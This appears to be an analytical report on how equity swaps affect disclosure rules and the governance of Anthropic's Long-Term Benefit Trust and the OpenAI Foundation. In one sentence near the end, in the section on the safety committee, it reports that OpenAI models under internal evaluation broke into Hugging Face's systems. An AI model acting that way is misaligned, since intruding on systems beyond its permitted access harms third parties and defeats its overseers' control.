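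Both judges relied on TCI's switch from swaps to shares before the contest. Winter took it to show that the swaps had given TCI no votes, while Kaplan took it to show only that dealers' votes were less certain than TCI's own, and TCI kept most of its swaps. Winter's rule is easier to follow, since an investor can tell in advance whether it has to report. But the reporting law is meant to warn the market that control of a company may be about to change, and on that measure Kaplan had the better argument, because TCI's swaps were its first step toward seats on the board and CSX's other shareholders could not see those swaps.

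### What American law requires now

An investor that beneficially owns more than 5% of a class of a listed company's voting shares must disclose this publicly. Investors who may want to influence the company file a long form, Schedule 13D, while passive investors can file a shorter one. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) cut the Schedule 13D deadline from 10 calendar days to five business days, according to *Shorter Filing Deadlines and Expanded Disclosure* by the law firm Proskauer.

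A cash-settled swap on one company's stock does not normally count toward the 5% threshold. In 2010, Congress provided that such swaps confer beneficial ownership only to the extent that the SEC decides by rule. The SEC readopted its existing definition in 2011 without adding a specific test for swaps, and it has continued to rely on guidance since then. In 2023, it dropped a proposal to treat anyone who held certain cash-settled derivatives with control in mind as the owner of the underlying shares, according to McDermott's *Final SEC Rules Amending Schedule 13G and 13D Beneficial Ownership Reporting*.

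The 2023 guidance formally covers cash-settled derivatives *other than* security-based swaps, the legal category that includes a total-return swap on a single stock. For those swaps the 2011 guidance still applies, and *More on Section 13(d) Reform* (2023) describes the newer guidance as consistent with it. Law firms' summaries, including those of Pillsbury and King & Spalding, give three situations in which the holder counts as an owner:

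- The contract gives the holder power over how someone votes or sells the shares, directly or indirectly.
- The holder uses the contract as part of a scheme to evade reporting.
- The holder has a right to acquire the shares within 60 days, or acquires such a right at any date as part of an attempt to influence control. An informal understanding attached to a nominally cash-settled contract can be enough.

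An investor that copied TCI today would therefore run some legal risk, especially if its emails discussed avoiding disclosure. An investor that used plain cash-settled swaps and had no understanding with its dealers would probably not have to report. In theory, eight dealers could each hold 4.9% of a company's shares as a hedge, or 39% in total, without any of them reaching the disclosure threshold.

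An investor that must file a Schedule 13D for reasons other than its swaps must also list the swaps on it, according to Morrison Foerster's *U.S. SEC Adopts Amendments to Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rules*. An activist with swaps on 10% of a company's shares must therefore disclose both the swaps and its shares if it owns another 5.1% outright, but may not have to disclose either if it owns 4.9%.

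The SEC's definition of the securities covered by the 5% rule excludes non-voting shares, but a holder who can convert them into voting shares within 60 days counts as the owner of the voting shares. A swap on non-voting stock is therefore even less likely to require disclosure than a swap on ordinary stock. This makes little difference to control while the stock has no vote, but the public could be unaware of a very large economic stake.

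For a company as valuable as Anthropic, 5% is also a high threshold. At a value of $1 trillion, 5% of the whole company is $50 billion. The figure can be lower for a company with several classes of voting shares, because the rule applies to each class separately. But a fund with several billion dollars of exposure could still be far below the threshold, and would not have to report under this rule even if every swap counted as shares.

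In December 2021, nine months after Archegos collapsed, the SEC proposed Rule 10B-1, which would have revealed such positions. Large swap holders would have had to report their names, their swaps and any related holdings, and the SEC would have made the reports public, according to a summary by AIMA, a trade body for hedge funds and similar investors. One proposed threshold for reporting was $300 million of exposure, which is 0.03% of the value of a $1 trillion company.

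The usual objection to this kind of disclosure is that it discourages investors from looking for badly run companies, because a fund that spends money on research needs to build its position before others copy it and push up the price. That is a serious argument about activism in general, but secrecy also protects a fund that wants to press a company to take more risk with other people's safety.

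The SEC never adopted the proposed rule on reporting large swap positions. On 12 June 2025 it withdrew 14 proposals from the tenure of its former chair Gary Gensler (Marcus, Tropp and colleagues, *SEC Withdraws Gensler-Era Shareholder Proposal Rule*, 2025), including this one (Free Writings & Perspectives, 2025). Details of individual swaps still go to data repositories that the SEC can inspect. But the public versions do not name the parties, so a company's directors and trustees cannot use them to find out who has a stake.

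### Britain and the European Union

British and EU rules come much closer to treating a swap like the shares themselves. The UK began in 2005 with companies facing a takeover bid. Anyone with an interest of 1% or more in such a company, including through swaps, must now disclose it. In 2009 the UK extended the disclosure of cash-settled positions to listed companies generally. Germany tightened its law after the Continental affair, and a 2013 EU directive required every member state to count cash-settled contracts with an economic effect similar to holding shares.

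| | Where reporting normally starts | Does a plain cash-settled swap count? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | More than 5% of a voting class | Usually not | Five business days for Schedule 13D |
| United Kingdom | 3% of votes | Yes | Two trading days for UK companies |
| European Union | 5% of votes, or lower if a member state chooses | Yes | Four trading days |

The EU formula multiplies the number of shares behind a contract by its delta, the amount by which the contract's value changes when the share price moves by one unit:

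Votes counted = N × delta

A total-return swap has a delta of 1, so a swap on 6% of a company's shares counts as 6% of the votes. An option on the same shares with a delta of 0.5 would count as 3%. The investor adds the resulting percentage to the votes from any shares it owns. Under these rules, Schaeffler would have had to reveal its position months before its bid, and TCI could not have reached 13.6% in secret.

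EU law also gives dealers a reason to stay out of votes. A bank that holds shares for trading can leave up to 5% of a company's votes out of its own reports, but only if it ensures that nobody votes the shares or otherwise uses them to intervene in the company's management. Unvoted shares can still defeat a proposal that needs a majority of all shares.

Each regime applies only to companies listed on its own regulated markets. Neither would cover a swap on a stock that trades only on Nasdaq, even if the holder and the dealer were both in London.

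## Anthropic: what a swap on its stock can reach

TCI could turn its swaps into seats on CSX's board because CSX's ordinary shareholders elected all twelve directors. At Anthropic, ordinary shareholders have just under half the vote on three of the seven directors and no vote on the other four.

### Five classes of stock

In 2023, Anthropic created the stock that lets the LTBT elect directors. In September 2026, the company was still asking shareholders to approve the founders' special votes, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) points out that the company's October registration statement describes five classes of common stock, only one of which is for sale.

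| Class | Economic rights | Votes | Holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Full | One per share; 49.9% of the general vote in total | The public and other ordinary shareholders |
| N | Same as Class A | None, except where the law requires one | Mainly strategic partners, such as Amazon and Google |
| T | None | Elects and removes four of the seven directors; no general vote | The LTBT |
| F | None | 50.1% of the general vote | A company that the seven co-founders own |
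| E | None | Certain limited matters only | Employees other than the co-founders |

The general vote covers whatever goes to shareholders as a whole, including the election of the three directors whom the LTBT does not choose.

Classes T, F and E pay no dividends and give their holders nothing if someone buys the company, so a total-return swap on them would have no return to pass on. Dealers can write swaps only on Class A and Class N, which have all of the economic rights and less than half of the general vote.

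The founders, by contrast, have votes that far exceed their stakes. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, owns about 2% of the company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. He also votes shares that belong to two charities, under irrevocable proxies filed with the registration statement (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). The charities keep the economic rights to those shares, so Anthropic already separates votes from money in several ways without swaps.

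### What a dealer's shares can vote on

A dealer that hedges a swap on Anthropic buys Class A, the only class that trades on the exchange. Its part of the general vote is:

Share of general vote = 49.9% × (dealer's Class A shares ÷ all Class A shares)

A dealer with 10% of Class A therefore has 4.99% of the general vote, and no vote on the LTBT's four directors. The 5% disclosure threshold applies to Class A alone, so a shareholder normally has to disclose its stake at about 2.5% of the general vote. If eight dealers each held 4.9% of Class A, just below the threshold, and all voted as one client wanted, they would have 19.6% of the general vote.

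None of this would win a swap holder one of the three ordinary seats. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) explained when the filing came out that nobody can outvote the founders. Even with the support of every dealer, index fund and private investor with Class A shares, a swap holder would lose by 0.2 percentage points. Those seats depend more on how the seven founders settle disagreements among themselves than on any number of hedge shares.

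An investor might instead want to force a sale of the company, since buyers usually pay more than the market price. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example. Musk offered so much that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they thought he was the wrong owner. Anthropic's directors would have more freedom to refuse. In Delaware the board also has to approve a merger before shareholders vote on it, and at Anthropic the founders could then vote it down. A buyer could bypass the board and buy Class A shares directly from their owners, but even owning all of them would not give it control of the company.

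Hedge shares have more weight when Class A votes separately. Delaware law gives a class its own vote on a charter amendment that would damage that class's particular rights, such as a proposal to halve the votes of each Class A share. The founders' special share would not count in that vote, so a dealer with 10% of Class A would have 10% of the vote. But the board has to propose a charter amendment first, so Class A holders can use this vote only to block changes.

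The split of votes could also change over time. On Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the LTBT will run Anthropic once enough founders have left. If the founders' 50.1% lapsed then and nothing replaced it, Class A would hold the whole general vote, and the same dealer's share of that vote would double to 10%. Investors could then contest the three ordinary seats, as TCI successfully did at CSX, but the LTBT would still choose the other four directors.

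### Class N and the missing vote

Amazon and Google together own 28% of the stock through Class N, according to the prospectus figures Zinner reports. Seven companies, including Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Broadcom, bought $26 billion of stock privately alongside the public offering, all of it Class N.

For an investor that wants to keep a stake for years, Class N is better than a swap in most respects. The holder pays no financing charge, gets no margin calls and does not depend on a dealer staying solvent. If its stake is large enough, it can also sue over how directors balance profit and public benefit, since that right depends on shares rather than votes. But Anthropic decides who can buy Class N from it, whereas any fund with enough margin can ask a dealer for a swap.

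According to Anthropic's registration statement, non-voting Class N shares generally convert to voting Class A shares when their holder sells or transfers them to an unaffiliated third party, and Class A shares cannot convert back.

Suppose 70% of the shares with economic rights are Class A and 30% are Class N, which is roughly what the partners' known holdings suggest. If Amazon sold its entire 14.6% of the company to outside investors, Class A would grow from 70% of those shares to 84.6%. The buyers would have 8.6% of the general vote (14.6 ÷ 84.6 × 49.9%). Those votes would all come from the previous Class A holders, who would fall from 49.9% to 41.3%, while the founders would stay at 50.1%.

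A swap could give outside investors the same economic stake without creating those votes. Amazon would keep its shares and promise to pay their gains to someone else, in return for a financing charge and compensation for any losses. A dealer might receive the return from Amazon and pay it to a hedge fund. The dealer's two positions would cancel out, so, unlike in an ordinary swap, it would not need to hedge by buying shares, and no votes would change hands.

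Such a deal would probably be much smaller than Amazon's whole stake. If Anthropic were valued at $1 trillion, a 14.6% stake would be worth $146 billion, close to Archegos's total exposure at its peak.

### Does a swap count as a transfer?

A Class N holder that wrote a swap on its shares might trigger their conversion to Class A if the charter's definition of a transfer covered the swap. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the charter Anthropic adopted in September 2026, before its listing, made an exception to that definition for when the LTBT entered into a voting agreement. This exception suggests that the definition is broad enough to cover some agreements about votes as well as outright sales.

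Charters with several share classes commonly define a transfer as passing on a share's legal title, an ownership interest in it, or control over its vote. A plain cash-settled swap passes on neither the title nor the vote. It arguably passes on an ownership interest, because it gives the counterparty the right to all of the share's gains, but lawyers who want to cover swaps usually name them. For example, the lock-up agreements that stop insiders from selling soon after an IPO typically ban swaps explicitly. Unless Anthropic's listed-company charter has similar wording, a cash-settled swap would probably leave Class N shares unchanged. A swap that required Amazon to deliver the shares, or to vote them as its counterparty wished, would be much more likely to count as a transfer.

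If the charter treated every swap as a transfer, Amazon could write a swap on its nonvoting Class N shares and have them become Class A, which carry votes. Amazon would then vote the shares while someone else bore their gains and losses. The same rule works at companies where founders have extra votes that lapse on transfer, because it stops founders from keeping those votes after passing on the risk.

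A sale combined with a swap is harder to guard against. If a Class N holder sold its shares to a dealer, took a swap on them and later bought them back, as Perry did with its Rubicon shares, the sale would generally turn the shares into Class A, and they would stay Class A after the buyback. The holder would gain votes without giving up its economic stake.

In the example above, Amazon would end up with 8.6% of the general vote, which could not elect a director with the founders at 50.1%. It would have to disclose such a large stake in Class A, it might need antitrust clearance to buy the shares back, and its agreements with Anthropic could forbid the maneuver. Amazon could also get the votes without a swap, by selling its Class N shares and buying Class A on the market. The swap would only protect it from price changes in between.

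### Who can overrule the LTBT

According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company regarded the LTBT as an experiment and built in "failsafe" provisions. These let large supermajorities of stockholders change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajorities rose as the trust gained power over the board.

An automated fact-check in Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* found that an earlier charter set two alternative thresholds after November 2024. The first was 85% of stockholders' voting power, and people who follow the company often cited only that one. The second was 75% of the founders' voting common stock, along with other conditions. So even before the listing, the founders' consent could have replaced the 85% vote if those other conditions were met.

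As of September 2026, the charter contained no such override. loops found that, under the charter, the LTBT's special stock could become ordinary stock only if both the LTBT and a supermajority of several share classes agreed. loops concluded that any way to dismantle the trust without its consent had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not yet published. The company filed that agreement with its registration statement on 26 October.

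Mowshowitz thinks founders and employees can together overrule the LTBT in the listed company. This fits the new share classes, because employees have a class of stock that votes only on certain limited matters, and overruling the LTBT would be an obvious one to include. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) similarly reports that changing the structure takes substantial agreement from several parties.

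Mowshowitz's summary does not give a threshold for the employees' vote. The 85% figure comes from the private company's rules and should be checked against the new trust agreement and charter before it is applied to the listed company.

For swaps, it matters more which shares count in an override than how high the threshold is. Each possible voting group would give a different weight to a dealer holding 10% of Class A:

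| Who votes on the override | Dealer's share of that vote |
|---|---|
| Founders through Class F and employees through Class E | 0% |
| All holders with a general vote | 4.99% |
| Class A holders, voting separately | 10% |

If founders and employees can act alone, as Mowshowitz's account implies, dealers' shares have no effect on the vote. An investor can't buy shares that carry a say in it either. The founders' company holds the only Class F share. Rijo reports that employees who leave for a competitor lose their Class E stock, so those votes belong to people who work at Anthropic or at least don't work for a competitor.

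Dealers' shares would matter if the rules also still allowed 85% of the general vote to remove the LTBT. The founders would then need another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70% of Class A. If dealers held 10% of Class A as hedges and never voted, the founders would need almost 78% of the rest, making the LTBT slightly harder to remove. Outside investors could not remove it this way without the founders, because all of Class A has only 49.9% of the vote.

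That removes one of the older worries about the trust, that an activist might buy enough stock to reach the supermajority, install managers who cared only about profit, and sell once the share price rose. An activist now has to persuade the founders first, with or without swaps.

Shareholders may also be able to take the trustees to court. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the lawyers who designed the trust, says that stockholders could enforce the trust's terms if they had held enough of the company's equity for long enough. A swap holder would not qualify, because it holds no equity. A dealer might qualify but would have little reason to sue.

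### Whether the LTBT is a real check

The LTBT's supporters can point to several features that protect it from outside investors. The trustees appoint their own successors by majority vote, after giving notice to a committee of Anthropic's board, so shareholders cannot vote in more compliant ones. According to Anthropic (2026), the trustees are independent of both its managers and its investors. They can also remove the directors they elect, which gives those directors a reason to keep listening to them.

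The trustees have used these powers to fill board seats, which is the easy part of their job. Their early choices included Jay Kreps, a software executive, and Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, according to the trust's chair in a January announcement (Anthropic, 2026). By October, loops listed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan as the trust's sitting directors.

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the website AI Lab Watch, is the best-known criticism of the trust. It argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything they disliked. Anthropic has answered part of this criticism by publishing the trust agreement. But the override remained a concern in June 2026, when Fortune (2026) described a paper that preferred Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's but warned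 that a supermajority of investors could end the trust.

Since the listing, the founders and employees have been the people to worry about. How much that matters depends on whom the trust is supposed to restrain. The structure protects well against impatient shareholders pushing a careful company into recklessness, because shareholders control neither the LTBT's four seats nor the founders' three. It protects much less well against Anthropic's own leaders talking themselves into a risk they shouldn't take, because they can overrule the trust when their staff agree.

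A supporter could reply that someone must be able to overrule the trustees. They are at most five people who choose their own colleagues, and they could make a terrible mistake or lose interest in the mission. Many of Anthropic's employees joined because they care about safety, so they may be a better backstop than Wall Street. Stokel-Walker reports that Kevin Frazier, who directs the University of Texas law school's AI program, called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". An override limits the harm to Anthropic if the trustees prove to be a bad choice.

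But founders and employees own stock too, and they are most likely to want an override when a lot of money depends on it. In 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and he was back within four days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. OpenAI's employees helped bring Altman back without a formal vote. If Anthropic's employees have one, its founders would have a lawful way to win a similar fight.

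The LTBT can also be weak without anyone overruling it. Jay Kreps left the board in May 2026, and loops noted that the trust had not replaced him by early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the charter at the time let the chief executive break a tie. Because the trustees had left a seat empty, the directors chosen by the trust could not outvote the others for about five months.

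According to Zinner, the trust's choice for one of its four seats needs additional approval, so the trust can fill only three of the seven board seats on its own. If people close to the founders give that approval, the trust's majority depends partly on them.

The trust's say over individual models is also disputed. A *Wall Street Journal* article, published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), said the trust could block important decisions. loops read the September charter more narrowly, as requiring Anthropic to warn the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, presumably so that the trust could try to stop them through its directors. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit rule giving the board the final say on releasing a dangerous model.

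On the narrower reading, to stop a release the trustees have to learn about the danger, persuade directors they cannot instruct, and get a majority of the board to act before the model is out. Replacing a director who refuses takes even longer. The trust is better suited to shaping the board over years than to stopping a particular launch.

None of this shows how the trustees would behave under financial pressure. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell University, told the Associated Press (in the article carried by ABC News) that the real test will come if public benefit becomes costly. In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) proposes a more specific test for investors, which is whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Anthropic has been listed for just over two weeks, and its stock has risen for most of that time.

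## OpenAI: what a swap does to profit caps and foundation control

For six years OpenAI limited both its investors' profits and their say in how it was run. It removed the profit caps in October 2025. The caps are still relevant to swaps because they restricted economic rights, which are what a swap passes on.

### The caps of 2019

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In March 2019 it set up a for-profit partnership, because it expected to need billions of dollars for computing and wanted to offer staff something like start-up shares. The nonprofit's board controlled the partnership. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a cap that OpenAI negotiated with each in advance, and the nonprofit owned any returns above it. The cap for first-round investors was 100 times their investment, and OpenAI expected lower multiples in later rounds (OpenAI, 2019).

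A cap of 100 times the investment is generous. In TechCrunch's example, an investor who put in $10 million would reach it only after making $1 billion. Some people worried at the time that OpenAI would end up no different from other AI start-ups. Even a much lower cap was remote for later investors. With a hypothetical cap of 10 times the investment, someone who bought in at the October 2024 valuation of $157 billion would have reached the cap only once OpenAI was worth about $1.57 trillion, which is above the valuation investors are paying today.

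The Information and The Economist reported in 2023 that OpenAI's profit caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, according to the online post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. If the increases compounded, a cap of 100 would reach about 620 in ten years. OpenAI had not acknowledged the change when the post appeared. The post argues that OpenAI is better described as a company that tends to negotiate caps with its investors than as a "capped-profit company".

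Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold financial stakes in the partnership at one time. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

### Whether a swap could have got round a cap

Suppose an investor put in $1 million, with returns capped at 100 times the investment. The investor could receive at most $100 million. If the stake would have been worth $300 million without the cap, the nonprofit would get the other $200 million.

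A swap on that investor's stake would not have helped anyone escape the cap. The swap holder receives whatever the stake earns, so its return is capped at the same level.

A contract on OpenAI's overall valuation could have paid more, because the cap would not have limited its payout. The table is for the case where the dealer holds the capped interest as its hedge, and it excludes the starting price and the financing charge.

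| Value of the stake without a cap | OpenAI pays the investor's interest | Nonprofit receives | Swap on the capped interest passes on | Contract on the valuation passes on | Dealer must find |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $50 million | $0 | $50 million | $50 million | $0 |
| $100 million | $100 million | $0 | $100 million | $100 million | $0 |
| $300 million | $100 million | $200 million | $100 million | $300 million | $200 million |

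In the last row, OpenAI owes exactly what it owed before. The extra $200 million comes from the dealer. In general, the amount the dealer has to find is:

Excess = max(V − K × I, 0)

The profit cap took from an investor any value of the stake above a fixed multiple of the amount invested. That excess equals the payoff of a call option whose strike price is the cap. An investor who wanted to undo the cap would therefore have needed only to keep the capped interest and buy such an option.

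It would have been hard to find a dealer to sell a swap that paid returns above OpenAI's profit cap. A dealer that writes a swap on Anthropic can cover itself by buying Anthropic shares, but no OpenAI investor could sell a dealer the returns above the cap, because they belonged to the nonprofit. Without a deal with the nonprofit, the dealer would have faced an unlimited loss if OpenAI became enormously valuable. No such contract seems to be public.

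The contract would have weakened only one of the cap's two purposes. It would not have affected OpenAI's stated aim for most of the value it created to benefit everyone, since the nonprofit would still have received its $200 million and the excess would have moved from one private party to another.

The caps were also meant to limit investors' appetite for profit. An investor that has reached its cap gains nothing from further growth, so it has no financial reason to press for a risky release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of legal advocates and AI policy campaigners that has followed the restructuring, says the caps limited investors' influence in futures where OpenAI grows exceptionally powerful. With a valuation contract, an investor at its $100 million cap would gain another $100 million if the company doubled in value. The dealer would lose the same amount, so private parties'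 combined financial interest in growth would not change. But an early investor may be able to press its case directly with the chief executive, which the dealer probably can't do.

The rule about directors' stakes had a more practical weakness, because it covered only stakes *in the partnership*. A director with a contract on OpenAI's valuation would not have held such a stake, so on a literal reading that director could have voted on conflicts between profit and the mission. The director would still have owed a duty of loyalty to the nonprofit, but other directors could have enforced it only if they knew about the contract.

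### What replaced the caps

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, and renamed the nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation. Everyone with a stake now holds ordinary stock with no cap on its return, so a swap on this stock would not bypass a profit cap. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the holdings at that date as 26% for the Foundation, roughly 27% for Microsoft, and 47% for current and former employees and other investors.

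In exchange for its 26%, then worth about $130 billion, the Foundation gave up its claim to everything above the caps. Its direct stake before that was reportedly only about 2%, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). Whether the exchange was a good one depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Let C be the most that all the capped holders could ever have received, and V the total that OpenAI eventually pays out. Ignoring the 2%, the old arrangement gives the nonprofit more when:

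V − C > 0.26 × V, or V > 1.35 × C

Below that level, the Foundation is better off with its stock, often by a great deal. Above it, the exchange leaves the public worse off, and the caps were meant for those outcomes. OpenAI never disclosed the caps in full, so nobody outside the company can calculate C.

OpenAI's fundraising since then has diluted the Foundation, but 26% is still the last percentage the company has stated. An estimate is possible. In the spring OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). If that valuation includes the new money, and the Foundation bought none of the new shares, its stake fell to:

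26% × (852 − 122) ÷ 852 = 22.3%

The OpenAI Foundation probably owns about 22% or 23% of OpenAI today, worth around $280 billion at the latest valuation. The figure is nearer 23% if OpenAI has yet to issue the shares for $35 billion of Amazon's investment, which depends on a listing or a technological milestone. The current round, for up to $20 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation, would further reduce the stake by less than half a percentage point. New stock for employees or acquisitions would also reduce it.

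The published dollar values are consistent with this. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* valued the Foundation's stake at over $180 billion during the spring fundraising, and Not For Private Gain put it at close to $200 billion in September. Microsoft took part in the spring round (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*), so it should have lost a smaller fraction of its holding than the Foundation did.

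The Foundation also has a warrant, a right to receive more shares if OpenAI's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. The restructuring valued the company at about $500 billion, so it would have to be worth about $5 trillion to reach the target, or more if OpenAI keeps issuing shares. On the estimate above, the share price has roughly doubled so far.

Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to favor speed over caution. The warrant is worth nothing whether the share price reaches nine times its starting level or the company collapses, so it does reward gambling. But the Foundation's ordinary stock is a larger influence. A tax filing valued the stock at $140.2 billion at the end of 2025 and the Foundation's rights to further shares, presumably the warrant, at $26.8 billion, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's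 *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Unlike Anthropic's trustees, the Foundation gains when the share price of the company it controls rises, and it would need its own hedge to avoid that.

### The Foundation's powers

OpenAI had originally planned to end the nonprofit's control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities in their states and could have challenged OpenAI's restructuring. They agreed not to object only after OpenAI accepted the conditions listed in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and in a memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025).

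The Foundation controls OpenAI through special shares called Class N, which give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors, as well as the power to remove them. It would have these powers however much ordinary stock it owned, whether 26%, 22% or 2%. Anthropic also has a Class N stock, but it carries no general vote.

The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or its material assets, issue more Class N shares, or, with some exceptions, create new stock that votes on directors. It needs the same approval for any charter change that would particularly harm the Class N holder.

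A swap holder cannot gain any of this control by acquiring shares. Even if a fund had swaps on half of OpenAI's ordinary stock, and its dealers held all the underlying shares as a hedge and voted them as the fund wished, they could not appoint a single director.

| Power | Who has it | Do ordinary shares' votes matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint directors | The Foundation | No |
| Remove directors | The Foundation, or two-thirds of shareholders within limits | Yes, for the shareholders' route |
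| Approve a sale, a new mission or new voting stock | The Foundation, in addition to any shareholder vote the law requires | They can help block a change, but cannot replace the Foundation's approval |
| Halt a model's release | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee | No |

### The one power that depends on share votes

In its account, OpenAI says that the Foundation can replace directors at any time, but does not mention that other shareholders can remove them too. Not For Private Gain found that the company's charter lets shareholders remove a director by a two-thirds vote, although shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

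The Foundation's ordinary stock does matter in this vote. If each share has one vote and the threshold is two-thirds of all shares, the part of the remaining stock that an opponent needs is:

Share of other votes needed = (2/3) ÷ (1 − f)

If the Foundation holds 26% of the stock, opponents need about 90% of everyone else's votes for removal. At 22% they need about 85%, and at 15% they would need 78%. By diluting that stake, each funding round makes removal slightly easier, but it doesn't change the power to appoint.

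Shares that dealers hold as hedges could help either the Foundation or its opponents. Suppose the Foundation has 22% of the shares and dealers hold 10% as hedges. The opponents need 98% of the remaining shares if the dealers never vote, but about 83% if the dealers vote with them.

Microsoft has far more influence over a removal vote than any dealer. Unless it has sold stock, it should still own well over a fifth of the company, and together with the Foundation it can easily defeat a removal. An activist with swaps would have to win over Microsoft first.

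Investors who removed a director would not gain a seat, because the Foundation appoints the replacement. They also could not remove members of the Foundation's own board, because a nonprofit has no shareholders. The power is more useful as a threat. A director who knows that investors could remove three members of a nine-person board in a year may be less willing to annoy them, although the threat is weak today because removal takes so many votes.

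### Safety decisions and the committee

When the company's directors decide safety and security issues, they must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. On paper, this is stricter than the balancing that Delaware law requires of Anthropic's directors. If OpenAI delayed a dangerous model and swap dealers then sold off their hedge shares, the directors could not lawfully treat investors' losses as a reason to reverse the delay.

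Directors could, however, treat OpenAI's need for money as part of the mission. A director who believes that the world is safer with OpenAI at the frontier will worry about anything that makes its next funding round harder. The rule does not prevent that reasoning, which will come up often at a company with more than $665 billion of chip and data center commitments, the July figure that Deutscher cites. The rule also does not cover other decisions where profit and the mission can conflict. Not For Private Gain gives lobbying as an example.

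The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees how the whole group develops and deploys models. Under the agreement with the California Attorney General, it can demand extra safeguards or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. A contract between the Foundation and the company must also give the committee an effective right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's, though he can attend all the company's board meetings as an observer.

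Shareholders do not vote on the committee's decisions, so a swap cannot change those decisions by moving votes. The committee has more direct power over models than the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) has at Anthropic.

Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and that its requests for more information had caused other delays. He said the company had not pushed back, according to Not For Private Gain. When the restructuring closed, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted a critic named Weissman, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence of it ever imposing its values on the business. Kolter's testimony partly answers that complaint. But without knowing how long the delays lasted or what they cost, it is hard to say how the committee would fare if a delay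 threatened a funding round.

The committee also has to know about a danger before it can act. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under internal evaluation had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The committee's power to stop releases was little use here because OpenAI had not released the models. Its wider oversight did cover such testing, but OpenAI has not made clear whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs. The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company.

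### The same people on both boards

The Foundation has strong formal powers, but much of their value depends on whether its directors are willing to use them against the company. Most of those directors also sit on the company's board, and when the restructuring closed, Kolter was the only one who did not. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* described the Foundation's directors as largely deferring to Altman, the chief executive.

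The attorneys general tried to reduce this overlap by requiring that, within a year, at least one more director serve only on the Foundation's board. By September 2026, about a month before the deadline, OpenAI had not named one. It had added two new directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. Each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

Because the Foundation's board overlaps with the company's, anyone who persuades the company's directors has persuaded nearly all of the people meant to oversee them. Investors without votes have tried to sway directors before, when they joined the pressure to bring Altman back in November 2023. OpenAI says the overlap avoids fragmented governance, and it arguably also keeps the Foundation well informed.

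A director's own swap is a more specific risk. The California Attorney General required a majority of the company's directors to be independent, with no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment. That requirement is broader than the 2019 rule about stakes in the partnership, and it would plainly cover a large swap on OpenAI's value. But the company's board decides who is independent, and it can't consider a swap it doesn't know about.

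### What a listing could change

OpenAI's restrictions on transferring its shares make it hard for a dealer to hedge a swap today. After a listing, a dealer could buy ordinary shares on the exchange, along with any votes they carry on removing directors. New shares sold in the offering would dilute the Foundation further. The directors have a strong reason to list, because a listing would satisfy the condition on Amazon's $35 billion.

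A listing would help in one respect, because directors of OpenAI Group could no longer lawfully keep swaps on its shares secret. American securities law requires directors of listed companies to report their trades in the company's stock, including swaps, usually within two business days. The rule would less clearly cover someone who sits only on the Foundation's board, such as Kolter, even though he chairs the committee that can halt a release.

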